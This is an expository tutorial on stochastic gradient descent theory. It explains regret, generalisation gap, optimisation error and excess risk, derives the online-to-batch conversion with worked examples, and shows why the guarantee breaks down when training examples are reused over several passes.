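# Regret, stability and generalisation: what guarantees for stochastic gradient methods say about test performance

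## What do regret, training error and generalisation error measure?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. It starts with some initial parameters and goes through the training examples one at a time, making a small change to the parameters to reduce the model's error on each. The goal is low error on examples that were not used in training. Theorists have two kinds of guarantee for SGD. One concerns regret, which is how much worse the method does over a sequence of examples than the best single model for that sequence. The other concerns generalisation, which is about how error on new examples compares with error on the training examples. A theorem about one is easy to mistake for a theorem about the other, and knowing the definitions is the best way to avoid this.

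### The setting

The training set S = (z_1, …, z_n) consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. An example z might be a photograph paired with its correct label. A model has a vector of parameters w (the weights, in a neural network). The loss function f(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on example z, and might be the squared difference between a predicted price and the actual one.

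At step t, SGD takes the training example with index i_t and makes the update

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇f(w_t; z_{i_t}).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers that loss. The step size η, also called the learning rate, scales this move. A pass, or epoch, goes through all n examples once, so k passes take T = kn steps. For example, ten passes over 50,000 examples take 500,000 steps.

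*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) describes two popular schemes for ordering examples: shuffle them once and cycle through them, or pick one at random at every step. Under random picking, n steps are only loosely a pass, because some examples come up several times and, when n is large, about 37% do not come up at all. Examples therefore start to repeat well before step n.

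Write ŵ for the model that SGD finally outputs, which may be the last w_t or the average of all of them.

### Loss on old examples and on new ones

The quantity everyone cares about is the population risk,

F(w) = E_{z∼D}[f(w; z)],

the expected loss of w on a fresh example from D. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has D. Test loss, the average loss on held-out examples, is an estimate of it. What the training procedure can get at is the empirical risk, or training loss,

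F_S(w) = (1/n) · [f(w; z_1) + … + f(w; z_n)],

the average loss of w on the n training examples.

For a model that somebody fixed before collecting S, the training loss is a fair estimate of the population risk: sometimes too high, sometimes too low, right on average. That stops being true once S has influenced the choice of w. A program that stores every training photograph with its label and guesses on all others has a training loss of zero and is useless. The generalisation gap,

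F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ),

is the population risk of the model minus its own training loss. A positive gap means that the model does worse on new examples than on the ones SGD used. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, subtract in this order. Hardt and colleagues subtract the other way round, as does Koren, in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, so in their notation an overfitted model has a negative gap. It is worth checking the sign before comparing two papers.

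A small gap is no recommendation by itself. A model that ignores its training data entirely has an average gap of zero. One also has to ask how well SGD did the job it was working on, namely making the training loss small. Let w_S be an empirical risk minimiser, a model with the lowest possible training loss. The optimisation error,

F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S),

is the amount of training loss that a perfect optimiser would still have removed.

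Finally, let w⋆ be the model with the lowest population risk in the class. The excess risk,

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆),

is how much worse the trained model does on new examples than the best model of its kind. "Good out-of-sample performance" means a small excess risk. The standard is relative: if the class contains only straight lines and the truth is a circle, a model can have almost no excess risk and still predict badly. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, calls a small excess risk the best one can hope for, since several different parameter settings may share the lowest population risk and no method could then single out the "true" one.

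### Regret

Regret belongs to a different set-up, online learning, which has no training set and needs no distribution. In each round t the learner commits to parameters w_t, a loss function f_t arrives, and the learner incurs the loss f_t(w_t). After T rounds, the regret against a fixed model u is

Regret_T(u) = [f_1(w_1) + … + f_T(w_T)] − [f_1(u) + … + f_T(u)],

the learner's total loss minus the total loss u would have had on the same rounds. The model u is the comparator. Writers who speak of "the regret" without naming u mean the regret against the best comparator for the whole sequence, which nobody can identify until the sequence is over.

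*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) illustrates regret with a guessing game. In every round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. Orabona proves that if the player always guesses the average of the numbers so far, the regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess. That is about 32 over a thousand rounds, or 0.03 a round, and about 59 over a million, or 0.00006 a round. Orabona calls a learner "no-regret" when its regret divided by T shrinks to zero or below as T grows, for every fixed comparator.

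A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is one half, and its squared loss is 0.25 in every round. The learner's guesses settle near one half too, so its regret stays small while its predictions remain poor. Regret can also be negative, because the learner may change its model between rounds while the comparator stays fixed.

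Orabona points out that "overfitting" and "generalization gap" are meaningless in online learning, which has no split into training and testing. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes optimisation error as ill-defined in the online setting, since there is no single fixed function to minimise, and suggests regret divided by T as the quantity to compare with it. Getting from regret to excess risk requires a further argument, online-to-batch conversion, which has its own conditions.

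### Splitting the excess risk

Excess risk is the target, but it contains two things that nobody can observe, F(ŵ) and F(w⋆). The usual way forward is to add and subtract training losses until the pieces become manageable:

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S)] + [F_S(w_S) − F_S(w⋆)] + [F_S(w⋆) − F(w⋆)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is an identity. The first bracket is the generalisation gap and the second is the optimisation error. Two other terms remain.

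The remainder F_S(w_S) − F_S(w⋆) can never be positive, because w_S has the lowest training loss of any model, w⋆ included. The remainder F_S(w⋆) − F(w⋆) can have either sign on a particular training set, but its average over training sets is exactly zero. The best model w⋆ depends on D and not on the sample, so it is one of those models fixed in advance for which the training loss is right on average. Taking expectations and dropping the remainders gives

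E[excess risk] ≤ E[generalisation gap] + E[optimisation error].

Hardt and colleagues prove as a lemma that the expected lowest training loss is at most the lowest population risk. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin three times and choose the constant guess, heads or tails, that makes fewer errors on those tosses. A quarter of the time all three tosses agree and the error rate is zero; otherwise it is one third. Because we choose the guess after seeing the tosses, its average error rate on them is 0.25, whereas any guess has an expected error rate of 0.5 on future tosses.

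Lei and colleagues split the excess risk into only two terms and call F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w⋆) the optimisation error. Their decomposition is an equality in expectation, but their optimisation error can be negative, because a model that fits the training set closely often has a lower training loss than w⋆.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a training loss of 0.05, where the lowest possible is 0.03, and a test loss of 0.30, where the lowest possible is 0.20. We treat the test figures as exact population risks.

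| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | 0.30 − 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Optimisation error | 0.05 − 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Excess risk | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The two remainders together | 0.03 − 0.20 | −0.17 |

The true excess risk is 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.17 = 0.10. The upper bound, which leaves out the remainders, is 0.27, nearly three times as large. Most of this model's large gap reflects a training loss far below anything achievable on new data and does not add to its excess risk.

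A second model with the same test loss of 0.30 but a training loss of 0.28 has a generalisation gap of only 0.02 and an optimisation error of 0.25. The bound is again 0.27 and the excess risk is again 0.10. The two models perform equally well on new examples, although the first has more than ten times the generalisation gap of the second. A small gap and a small optimisation error together guarantee a small excess risk, but a large gap does not imply a large excess risk.

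The four losses in the table do not determine the regret, which also depends on the learner's losses during training. Suppose n = 1,000 and the learner's losses during its first pass, each recorded just before the update on that example, add up to 350. The best fixed model for this sequence is w_S, with a total loss of 1,000 × 0.03 = 30, so the regret is 320, or 0.32 a round. The total loss of w⋆ on the same examples should be roughly 200, so the regret against w⋆ is roughly 150, or 0.15 a round.

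### Convex, Lipschitz, smooth

Theorems about SGD need assumptions about the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters. For a model with a single parameter w, this shape is the curve of the loss plotted against w.

The loss f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its curve never falls below the curve. Equivalently, the curve never falls below any of its tangents, so f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ for all u and v. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum, which is what Chewi means by local information yielding global conclusions.

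The loss f is L-Lipschitz if it is never steeper than L, so that |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for any parameters u and v. With L = 5, moving the parameters by a distance of 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.05. Hardt and colleagues use this to convert a bound on the distance between two models' parameters into a bound on the difference in their losses.

The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes gradually: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. A smooth curve has no corners.

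No two of the three conditions, convexity, Lipschitz continuity and smoothness, imply the third. The function |w| is convex and 1-Lipschitz but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function w² is convex and 2-smooth, but its slope grows without limit, so it is Lipschitz only on a bounded range (2-Lipschitz between −1 and 1). This is one reason many theorems restrict the parameters to a bounded set. The function sin w is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth but not convex.

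The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights. Koren still thinks the convex case is worth studying, partly because the global minimum is easy to find there. Poor performance on new data must then come from a failure to generalise rather than from the optimiser getting stuck.

### What a bound is worth

A bound is an inequality that holds under certain assumptions, and bounds differ in what they average over. A bound in expectation limits the average over the random draw of the training set and the algorithm's own random choices. Because excess risk is never negative, a small expected excess risk means that large values are rare. For example, if the expected excess risk is 0.01, at most one run in ten can have an excess risk of 0.1 or more. The generalisation gap can have either sign, so an expected gap near zero could hide large positive and negative gaps that cancel.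 A high-probability bound avoids this problem because it holds for all but a small fraction δ of runs. Such bounds are harder to prove, and the results of Hardt and colleagues are all in expectation.

Most of these bounds are also worst-case bounds, which means they hold for every problem in some class, such as every distribution together with every convex L-Lipschitz loss. Chewi explains that a guarantee has to cover a class because, for a single problem, an "algorithm" that simply prints the right answer would win. The choice of class matters a great deal. For example, Chewi gives a theorem for functions on a d-dimensional unit cube, assuming only that they are L-Lipschitz. For any deterministic method that works by evaluating the function, some function in the class requires at least about (L/2ε)^d evaluations to get within ε of the minimum. With L = 1, ε = 0.05 and ten parameters, that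 is ten billion evaluations. Lower bounds of this kind show that the class contains a bad problem, but not whether such problems occur in practice.

An upper bound can be correct but vacuous, meaning weaker than what we know without it. For example, a theorem that gives an error rate of at most 130% is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%. For models that predict text, the natural comparison is the loss from random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives both a vacuous and a non-vacuous bound for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model for which random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits. With a calibration sample of 32,000, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. With 200,000, it is 14.84 bits, which is not vacuous but is still about twice the model's empirical loss of 7.37 bits. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes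 the vacuity of classical bounds for large networks mainly to the networks' very large number of parameters. Many theorems also give only a rate, such as "of order 1/√n", and omit the constants. Without the constants for a particular network, we can't tell whether the bound is vacuous for that network.

We can now state two questions precisely. If a theorem guarantees that SGD has small regret on a sequence of examples, what does that imply about F(ŵ), the population risk of the model it outputs? And if SGD goes through the same n examples k times, how does F(ŵ) change as k grows?

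## When does a regret bound imply good performance on new data?

Small regret implies small excess risk when the learner makes one pass over independent examples, the loss is convex, and the learner outputs the average of its models. The expected excess risk is then at most the expected regret divided by the number of examples. The proof first bounds the regret of gradient descent without using probability, then brings in the data distribution.

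### The regret of online gradient descent

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied decisions that someone must make before learning their cost, such as what a factory should produce before anyone knows what the products will be worth. In each round the learner picks w_t from a set W, a convex loss function f_t arrives, and the learner takes a gradient step. The step may lead outside W, in which case the method moves to the nearest point of W. This move is a projection, written Π:

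w_{t+1} = Π[w_t − η g_t], where g_t = ∇f_t(w_t).

If f_t is the loss on the t-th training example, this is SGD with a projection added. Where the loss has a corner and therefore no gradient, the method can use a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it.

Suppose W is closed and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), every point of W is within distance R of the starting point w_1, and every gradient has length at most L. Many texts write D instead of R, but here D is the data distribution. The proof below follows Kakade's lecture notes, *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*. Let u be any fixed model in W.

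Convexity comes first. The curve of f_t never falls below its tangent at w_t, so

f_t(w_t) − f_t(u) ≤ ⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩.   (1)

Next, expand the squared distance to u after the gradient step:

‖w_t − ηg_t − u‖² = ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².   (2)

Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so ‖w_{t+1} − u‖² is at most the left-hand side of (2). Rearranging, and using ‖g_t‖ ≤ L, gives

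⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ ≤ [‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²]/(2η) + ηL²/2.   (3)

The main idea, from inequalities (1) and (3) together, is that if the learner does much worse than u in some round, its next step brings it closer to u. The learner started at most R away from u, so this can't happen very often.

To make that precise, add up (3) over all T rounds. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first distance, which is at most R, and the last, which only helps:

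Regret_T(u) ≤ R²/(2η) + ηL²T/2.   (4)

A small step size makes the first term large and a large step size makes the second term large. With η = R/(L√T) both terms equal RL√T/2, and so

Regret_T(u) ≤ RL√T.   (5)

The regret bound holds for every sequence of convex losses with gradients of length at most L, even one that an opponent chooses to hurt the learner, and for every u in W, including the best model in hindsight. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

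With R = L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. A step size ten times too large or too small raises the bound in (4) to 505. The formula for η requires knowing T in advance, but MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) course notes include an exercise to show that the decreasing step size R/(L√t) gives the same bound up to a constant factor.

The same notes give an example of what can go wrong without small steps. Each round, a learner picks a number w between −1 and 1. The first loss is 0.5w, and after that the loss alternates between −w and w. Suppose the learner starts at 0 and then always picks the number with the lowest total loss so far. It moves to −1 just as the loss becomes −w, then to 1 just as the loss becomes w, and so on. Its loss is therefore 1 in every round after the first, whereas always choosing 0 has a loss of 0. Over 10,000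 rounds its regret is about 10,000. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 alternates between −0.005 and 0.005 on this sequence, and its regret is about 50.

### From regret to excess risk

Now let the losses come from training data. The t-th loss function is f_t(w) = f(w; z_t), the examples z_1, …, z_n are independent draws from D, and SGD makes one pass, so T = n. Each example is then a test case when it arrives and a training case afterwards, as MIT puts it. The conversion rests on this order of events:

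E[f(w_t; z_t)] = E[F(w_t)].   (6, freshness)

SGD computes w_t from z_1, …, z_{t−1} alone, and z_t is independent of those examples. The loss of w_t on z_t is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population risk of w_t, just as it would be for a model fixed in advance. Only this step of the argument requires z_t to be a new example.

The best model w⋆ does not depend on the sample at all, so E[f(w⋆; z_t)] = F(w⋆) as well. Subtracting this from (6), averaging over the n rounds and applying (5) with u = w⋆ gives

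(1/n) · E[F(w_1) + … + F(w_n)] − F(w⋆) = E[Regret_n(w⋆)]/n ≤ RL/√n.   (7)

This bounds the average population risk of n different models. To get a single model, let w̄ be the average of w_1, …, w_n. The population risk F is convex, because an average of convex functions is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function:

F(w̄) ≤ (1/n) · [F(w_1) + … + F(w_n)].   (8, convexity)

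Combining (7) and (8),

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ RL/√n.   (9)

The proof uses convexity twice, in (1) to bound the regret and in (8) to replace many models with one. The conversion from regret to performance on new data needs convexity only in (8).

With R = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the expected excess risk is at most 0.01, whereas the starting model w_1 can have an excess risk of up to RL = 1. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes a million examples, because making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much data.

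In the earlier worked example, the learner's average loss over its first pass was 0.35. By (6), this is an unbiased estimate of the average population risk of the models it went through, so their average excess risk was about 0.15, the same as the regret per round against w⋆. The larger regret against the empirical risk minimiser also bounds this excess risk in expectation, but more loosely, because no model chosen before the data arrived could be expected to match the minimiser's training loss.

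The argument in (6) to (8) does not depend on gradient descent. Kakade's *Online to Batch Conversions* applies the same steps to exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies parameters by factors where SGD adds to them. The resulting bound also shrinks like 1/√n but measures distances and gradients differently. Regret that grows more slowly gives a faster rate. In Orabona's guessing game, regret grows only logarithmically, so if the numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the average of the player's first 10,000 guesses has an expected excess risk of at most about 0.004.

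### Why no method can do much better

Koren credits Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983) with showing that the rate in (9) is minimax optimal up to constants. This means that no method can guarantee a better rate for every problem in the class, here every distribution with a convex, L-Lipschitz loss on a set of radius R. A method could still do better on particular problems, as in the guessing game.

A biased coin shows why. Let z be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, let w lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be −zw, so that R = L = 1. The coin lands heads either 50.5% or 49.5% of the time, and the learner doesn't know which. The best model is w = 1 in the first case and w = −1 in the second. Choosing the wrong one of these gives an excess risk of 0.02.

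After 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is 5,050 or 4,950, depending on the coin, with a standard deviation of 50. Going with the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, which gives an expected excess risk of about 0.003. No rule does better on average over the two coins, so every method has an expected excess risk of at least about 0.003 on one of them. The guarantee for one-pass SGD is 0.01, so no guarantee for this class can be more than about three times better.

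This lower bound needs only one parameter, and the upper bound (9) does not depend on the number of parameters. Without convexity, that number can matter a great deal, as in Chewi's theorem about the unit cube.

### Bounds that hold in almost every run

The bound in (9) is an average over training sets. The standard high-probability version is due to Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, a conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2004. They look at the error that each round's loss makes as an estimate of population risk,

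V_t = F(w_t) − f(w_t; z_t).

These errors are not independent, because w_t depends on all the earlier examples, so the usual results for averages of independent quantities don't apply. But whatever has happened before round t, the expected value of V_t is zero, for the same reason as in (6). A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. The classic example is the winnings from each bet when a gambler bets on fair coin tosses and chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results. Every bet is fair, so if the stakes are capped, the total winnings after n bets are very unlikely to be much more than √n times the cap. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality makes this precise.

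For losses between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

F(w̄) ≤ (average loss during the pass) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The first term is the learner's average loss, measured on each example before the learner trains on it, which can be recorded during training. In the worked example it was 0.35 with n = 1,000. For δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.08. If the loss function is convex and takes values between 0 and 1, the averaged model therefore has a population risk of at most 0.43, with 95% confidence.

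A bound on excess risk must also allow for chance variation in the comparator's losses. Kakade allows for it in both the learner's and the comparator's losses and gets a bound of RL/√n + 2√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Both terms shrink at the rate 1/√n, but for R = L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the regret term is 0.01 and the term for chance variation is 0.049, about five times as large.

When regret grows more slowly than √T, the allowance for luck also determines the rate. In the guessing game, it would raise the bound from 0.004 to about 0.05. For such cases, the lecture notes *online to batch* recommend the inequalities of Bernstein and Freedman, which account for the variance of the losses and can give tighter results.

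### Losses that are not convex

Averaging parameters is safe only if the loss is convex, because inequality (8) can fail for other losses. Without convexity, (6) still holds, so a model picked at random from the n models has expected population risk equal to the learner's expected average loss during the pass.

The perceptron is a linear classifier from the 1950s that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. MIT gives the classic theorem: if every input has length at most 1 and some line through the origin separates the two classes with a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most (1/0.1)² = 100 mistakes, however long the sequence. So if it goes through 10,000 independent examples once, a model picked at random from the 10,000 it used along the way has an expected error rate of at most 100/10,000 = 1% on new data.

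Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show how to choose a good model without picking one at random. For each w_t, they compute its average loss on the examples the learner had not yet seen when it produced w_t. They add a penalty that grows as the number of those examples shrinks, and choose the model with the lowest total. With high probability, the chosen model's risk is close to the learner's average loss during the pass. The loss only has to be bounded, and the method needs no separate validation set.

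This means that a neural network's first pass through its training data comes with a guarantee. Suppose a network classifies 50,000 independent images, each before training on it, and gets 40% of them wrong. With 95% confidence, the networks from that pass have an average error rate of at most 41.1% on new images. The theory can't predict the 40% in advance. That would take a regret bound, and the proof of (5) fails at its first line because a network's loss is not convex in its weights.

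### Training loss plays no part

Neither the empirical risk F_S nor the generalisation gap appears in (1) to (9). The regret sum differs from a training loss because it evaluates each of n different models on one example, whereas F_S(w̄) evaluates one model on all n examples. The proof therefore bounds excess risk directly, without splitting it into generalisation gap and optimisation error. It doesn't guarantee that either of those is small, and in the worst case one-pass SGD has a large generalisation gap even though its excess risk reaches the optimal rate.

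Ben Recht, who co-wrote *Train faster, generalize better*, discusses this conversion in the blog post *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026, reposted by Theory of Computing Report). Recht is not sure that regret against an adversary is a useful concept on its own, and calls the comparison with an all-knowing but fixed player a "weird setup". Recht values regret bounds because they are usually easy to prove and imply results people care about. One such result is the generalisation bound for independent data. Another is that two players with low regret in a repeated zero-sum game converge to an equilibrium, which is the basis of modern poker programs. Recht also describes most generalisation bounds in machine learning as artifacts of geometry. This is a fair description of (9), where the only substantial step is to expand a squared distance.

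Doubts about using regret alone seem less justified when the data arrive as a stream, as in online advertising and investment, two of MIT's examples. An investor who rebalances a portfolio every day cares directly about the losses along the way, though a single fixed portfolio may still be a poor standard of comparison.

### What the argument needs

Besides the bounds on distance and gradients, the argument requires that the loss is convex, the output is an average of the iterates, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and each example is used only once.

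Practitioners often keep the last model instead of the average, but (9) does not apply to the last model, which needs a separate analysis. The regret bound limits only the total over all rounds, and the total regret over 10,000 rounds can be 100 even if the last model is very bad.

The order of the data matters too. Suppose 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, are sorted so that all the cats come first. A learner that always repeats the previous photograph's label makes at most two mistakes, whereas always guessing "cat" or always guessing "dog" makes 5,000. The learner's regret is about −5,000, and dividing by n would give an excess risk of about −0.5, which is impossible. Each of the learner's models is a constant guess, so it is wrong on half of new photographs. The regret calculation is correct, but (6) is false for sorted data, because the next photograph is no longer an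 independent draw from the whole collection. If the photographs were an independent sample before the sorting, shuffling them makes (6) true again.

Even with shuffling, (6) no longer applies from the second pass on, because SGD has already used z_t to compute w_t. The same can happen within the first n steps if SGD picks its examples at random with replacement. The regret bound (5) still holds in both cases, since it covers every sequence, including one with repeats.

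## Why does the implication fail when examples are reused?

Over k passes the regret bound (5) remains true, but the best fixed model on the sequence is now the one that fits the training set best. Each training example comes up k times, so over T = kn rounds a fixed model u has a total loss of

k · [f(u; z_1) + … + f(u; z_n)] = T · F_S(u).

The model with the lowest total is the empirical risk minimiser w_S, and dividing the regret by T gives

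Regret_T(w_S)/T = (average loss during training) − F_S(w_S).   (10)

If this is small, the learner's average loss on the training examples, recorded as it processes them, is close to the lowest possible training loss. Neither the distribution D nor any new example appears in (10).

If SGD picks its examples at random with replacement, each pick is an independent draw from the n training examples. The conversion in (6) to (9) then works with F_S in place of F:

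E[F_S(w̄)] − F_S(w_S) ≤ RL/√T.

Orabona uses the conversion in this way to bound the training loss of a linear classifier. The theorem still holds, but a "fresh example" is now another draw from the same n training examples. With shuffled passes, even a bound on the training loss needs a separate argument, because (10) uses each model's loss on only one example. Orabona notes that a single pass without replacement can leave the training loss high.

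The biased coin from the last section shows that no similar bound can hold for population risk. With 10,000 tosses, every method has an expected excess risk of at least about 0.003 on one of the two coins. If SGD goes through those tosses 100 times, then T is a million and its regret per round is at most 0.001. If that were also a bound on excess risk, replaying old tosses would let SGD beat a limit that applies to every method.

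### The step that breaks

The implication fails at step (6), which requires z_t to be new to SGD. From the second pass on, SGD has already taken a step to reduce the loss on each example that arrives. The loss on that example is therefore usually lower than the loss on a new one, so it no longer estimates the population risk of w_t.

The average loss of the comparator w⋆ over the k passes is F_S(w⋆), which still has expected value F(w⋆), so the learner's expected average loss during training is at most F(w⋆) + RL/√T. But after the first pass, this loss is measured on examples the model has already been trained on.

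Hardt and colleagues also note that the classical guarantees for SGD are valid only if each example is used at most once. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) write that online-to-batch arguments "collapse immediately after the first pass". They also construct convex problems on which SGD itself overfits by the end of the second pass.

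### A lookup table

Suppose a learner makes repeated passes over 1,000 distinct inputs, say random twenty-digit numbers, each labelled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The learner keeps a table of numbers and their labels. If a number is in the table, the learner gives the stored label. Otherwise it guesses, and then stores the correct label. It makes about 500 mistakes in the first pass and none after that. The comparators are all possible tables, and the best of them makes no mistakes, so the regret stays at about 500 however many passes follow.

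| Training sequence | Rounds | Mistakes | Regret per round | Error on new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over 1,000 numbers | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 passes over the same numbers | 20,000 | 500 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 100 passes over the same numbers | 100,000 | 500 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 20,000 fresh numbers, once each | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 50% |

The table doesn't help on fresh numbers, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem requires low regret on independent fresh examples. The learner doesn't meet this condition, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The 50% error rate during the first pass is a correct estimate of the error on new numbers, but the 2.5% average over 20 passes is not.

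With coin-toss labels, the learner's excess risk is zero, because no model can predict a coin toss. The implication does fail when the labels are predictable. Suppose odd numbers get the label 1 and even numbers get 0, so a model that looks at the last digit makes no mistakes. The learner with the table still makes about 500 mistakes in the first pass and none later, and it still guesses on new numbers. After 20 passes, its regret per round is about 0.025, but its excess risk is 0.5.

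SGD on a convex loss can behave this way. Suppose the model has one parameter w_x for each possible number x, the labels are y = 1 or y = −1, and the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·w_x), a standard loss for classification. All parameters start at 0. With a step size of 1, the first step on x sets w_x to y. The loss on x is then 0, so later passes change nothing. The parameters for all other numbers stay at 0, so the model's output for those numbers favours neither label.

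### Other ways to have low regret and a poor model

Test performance can also be poor when the conversion works, because the comparators are sometimes poor. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and the class contains only two models, "always healthy" and "always ill". A learner that always answers "healthy" has essentially no regret and no excess risk, but it misses every ill patient. A richer class would contain better models, but low regret against it is harder to achieve. In the extreme case, the class of all lookup tables, no learner has low regret on fresh numbers with random labels. Some researchers also measure regret against a slowly changing comparator because a fixed one is sometimes not a natural standard, as Agarwal and Duchi (2011) mention in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*.

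The guarantee also covers only the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose an image classifier is wrong on 2% of daytime photographs and 40% of night-time ones. If 10% of the photographs in D were taken at night, its population risk is 5.8%. If 80% of the photographs users send it were taken at night, its error rate is 32.4%. The regret bound and the conversion are still correct, but they apply to the mix of photographs in D.

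The regret proof and the averaging step both fail for the non-convex function (w² − 1)². Its slope at w = 0 is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves and has a loss of 1 in every round. The model w = 1 has a loss of 0, so the regret after T rounds is T, and inequality (1) would require 1 ≤ 0. Averaging fails because w = −1 and w = 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Averaging neural networks causes a similar problem. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, but the average of the original and swapped networks generally computes a different function.

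### Keeping the last model

A regret bound does not guarantee that the last model performs well. A learner whose models are perfect for 9,999 rounds and always wrong in the last has a regret of only 1. Cutkosky (2019), in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, notes that very little is typically known about any individual model that an online learner produces.

SGD on a convex, Lipschitz loss behaves much better than this. *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2018) proves that with step sizes of 1/√t the last model's error is at most of order log T/√T with high probability, compared with 1/√T for the average. The paper also shows that the logarithm is unavoidable with these step sizes, by constructing a convex function on which gradient descent gets worse at every step, even without noise, and ends at least ln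 T/(32√T) above the minimum. For T = 10,000 that is about 0.003, less than the 0.01 that (9) guarantees for the average, so the example matters more for the theory of rates than for a run of this length. Averaging only the last 100 models would halve the 0.003. Removing the logarithm requires averaging a constant fraction of all the models.

According to *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026), with a fixed step size of the usual order 1/√n, the last model is suboptimal even when there is only one parameter. *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (2026) describes earlier results in which non-standard step sizes restore the optimal rate if the number of steps is known in advance. For AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients, *Revisiting AdaGrad in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that the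 last model's error can shrink arbitrarily slowly on a class of problems where the averaged model's error shrinks at a definite rate.

Cutkosky's remedy is to compute each gradient at the running average of the learner's models instead of at its latest model. The method then computes its last gradient at the final average, whose expected excess risk is at most the expected regret divided by T.

For non-convex losses, the fallback is to choose one of the models at random, which ignores how well each one did. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that is never worse than the random choice on average and is better when the models differ in quality. For example, suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and each gets one fresh test example. If only one model gets its example right, the rule chooses that model; otherwise it tosses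 a coin. The chosen model is right 72% of the time on average, compared with 70% for a random choice. The improvement requires independent tests. The paper also shows that when later tests can depend on the results of earlier ones, as with the losses SGD records during training, any rule that sometimes beats the random choice must sometimes do worse.

### Data that are dependent but not repeated

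Some of the theory still holds when examples are not independent. Agarwal and Duchi prove a conversion for mixing sequences, in which examples far apart are nearly independent. Today's temperature, for instance, depends on yesterday's but hardly at all on the temperature on a given day ten years ago. Agarwal and Duchi assume that the distribution of the example τ steps ahead, given everything up to now, approaches a fixed distribution D as τ grows. A coefficient β(τ) measures the remaining difference, from 0 (none) to 2 (no overlap). They also assume that the learner moves its parameters by at most κ_t in step t.

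Their proof tests w_t on z_{t+τ} instead of z_t. That example is nearly fresh, so the loss on it is nearly an unbiased estimate of the population risk of w_t. And because the learner moves slowly, this loss is close to the loss of w_{t+τ} on the same example, which is part of the regret sum. If no two models in W are more than B apart, then for every τ

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ E[Regret_n(w⋆)]/n + LB·β(τ) + (τ − 1)(L/n)(2B + κ_1 + … + κ_n).   (11)

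For independent data we can take τ = 1 with β(1) = 0, which leaves only the regret term.

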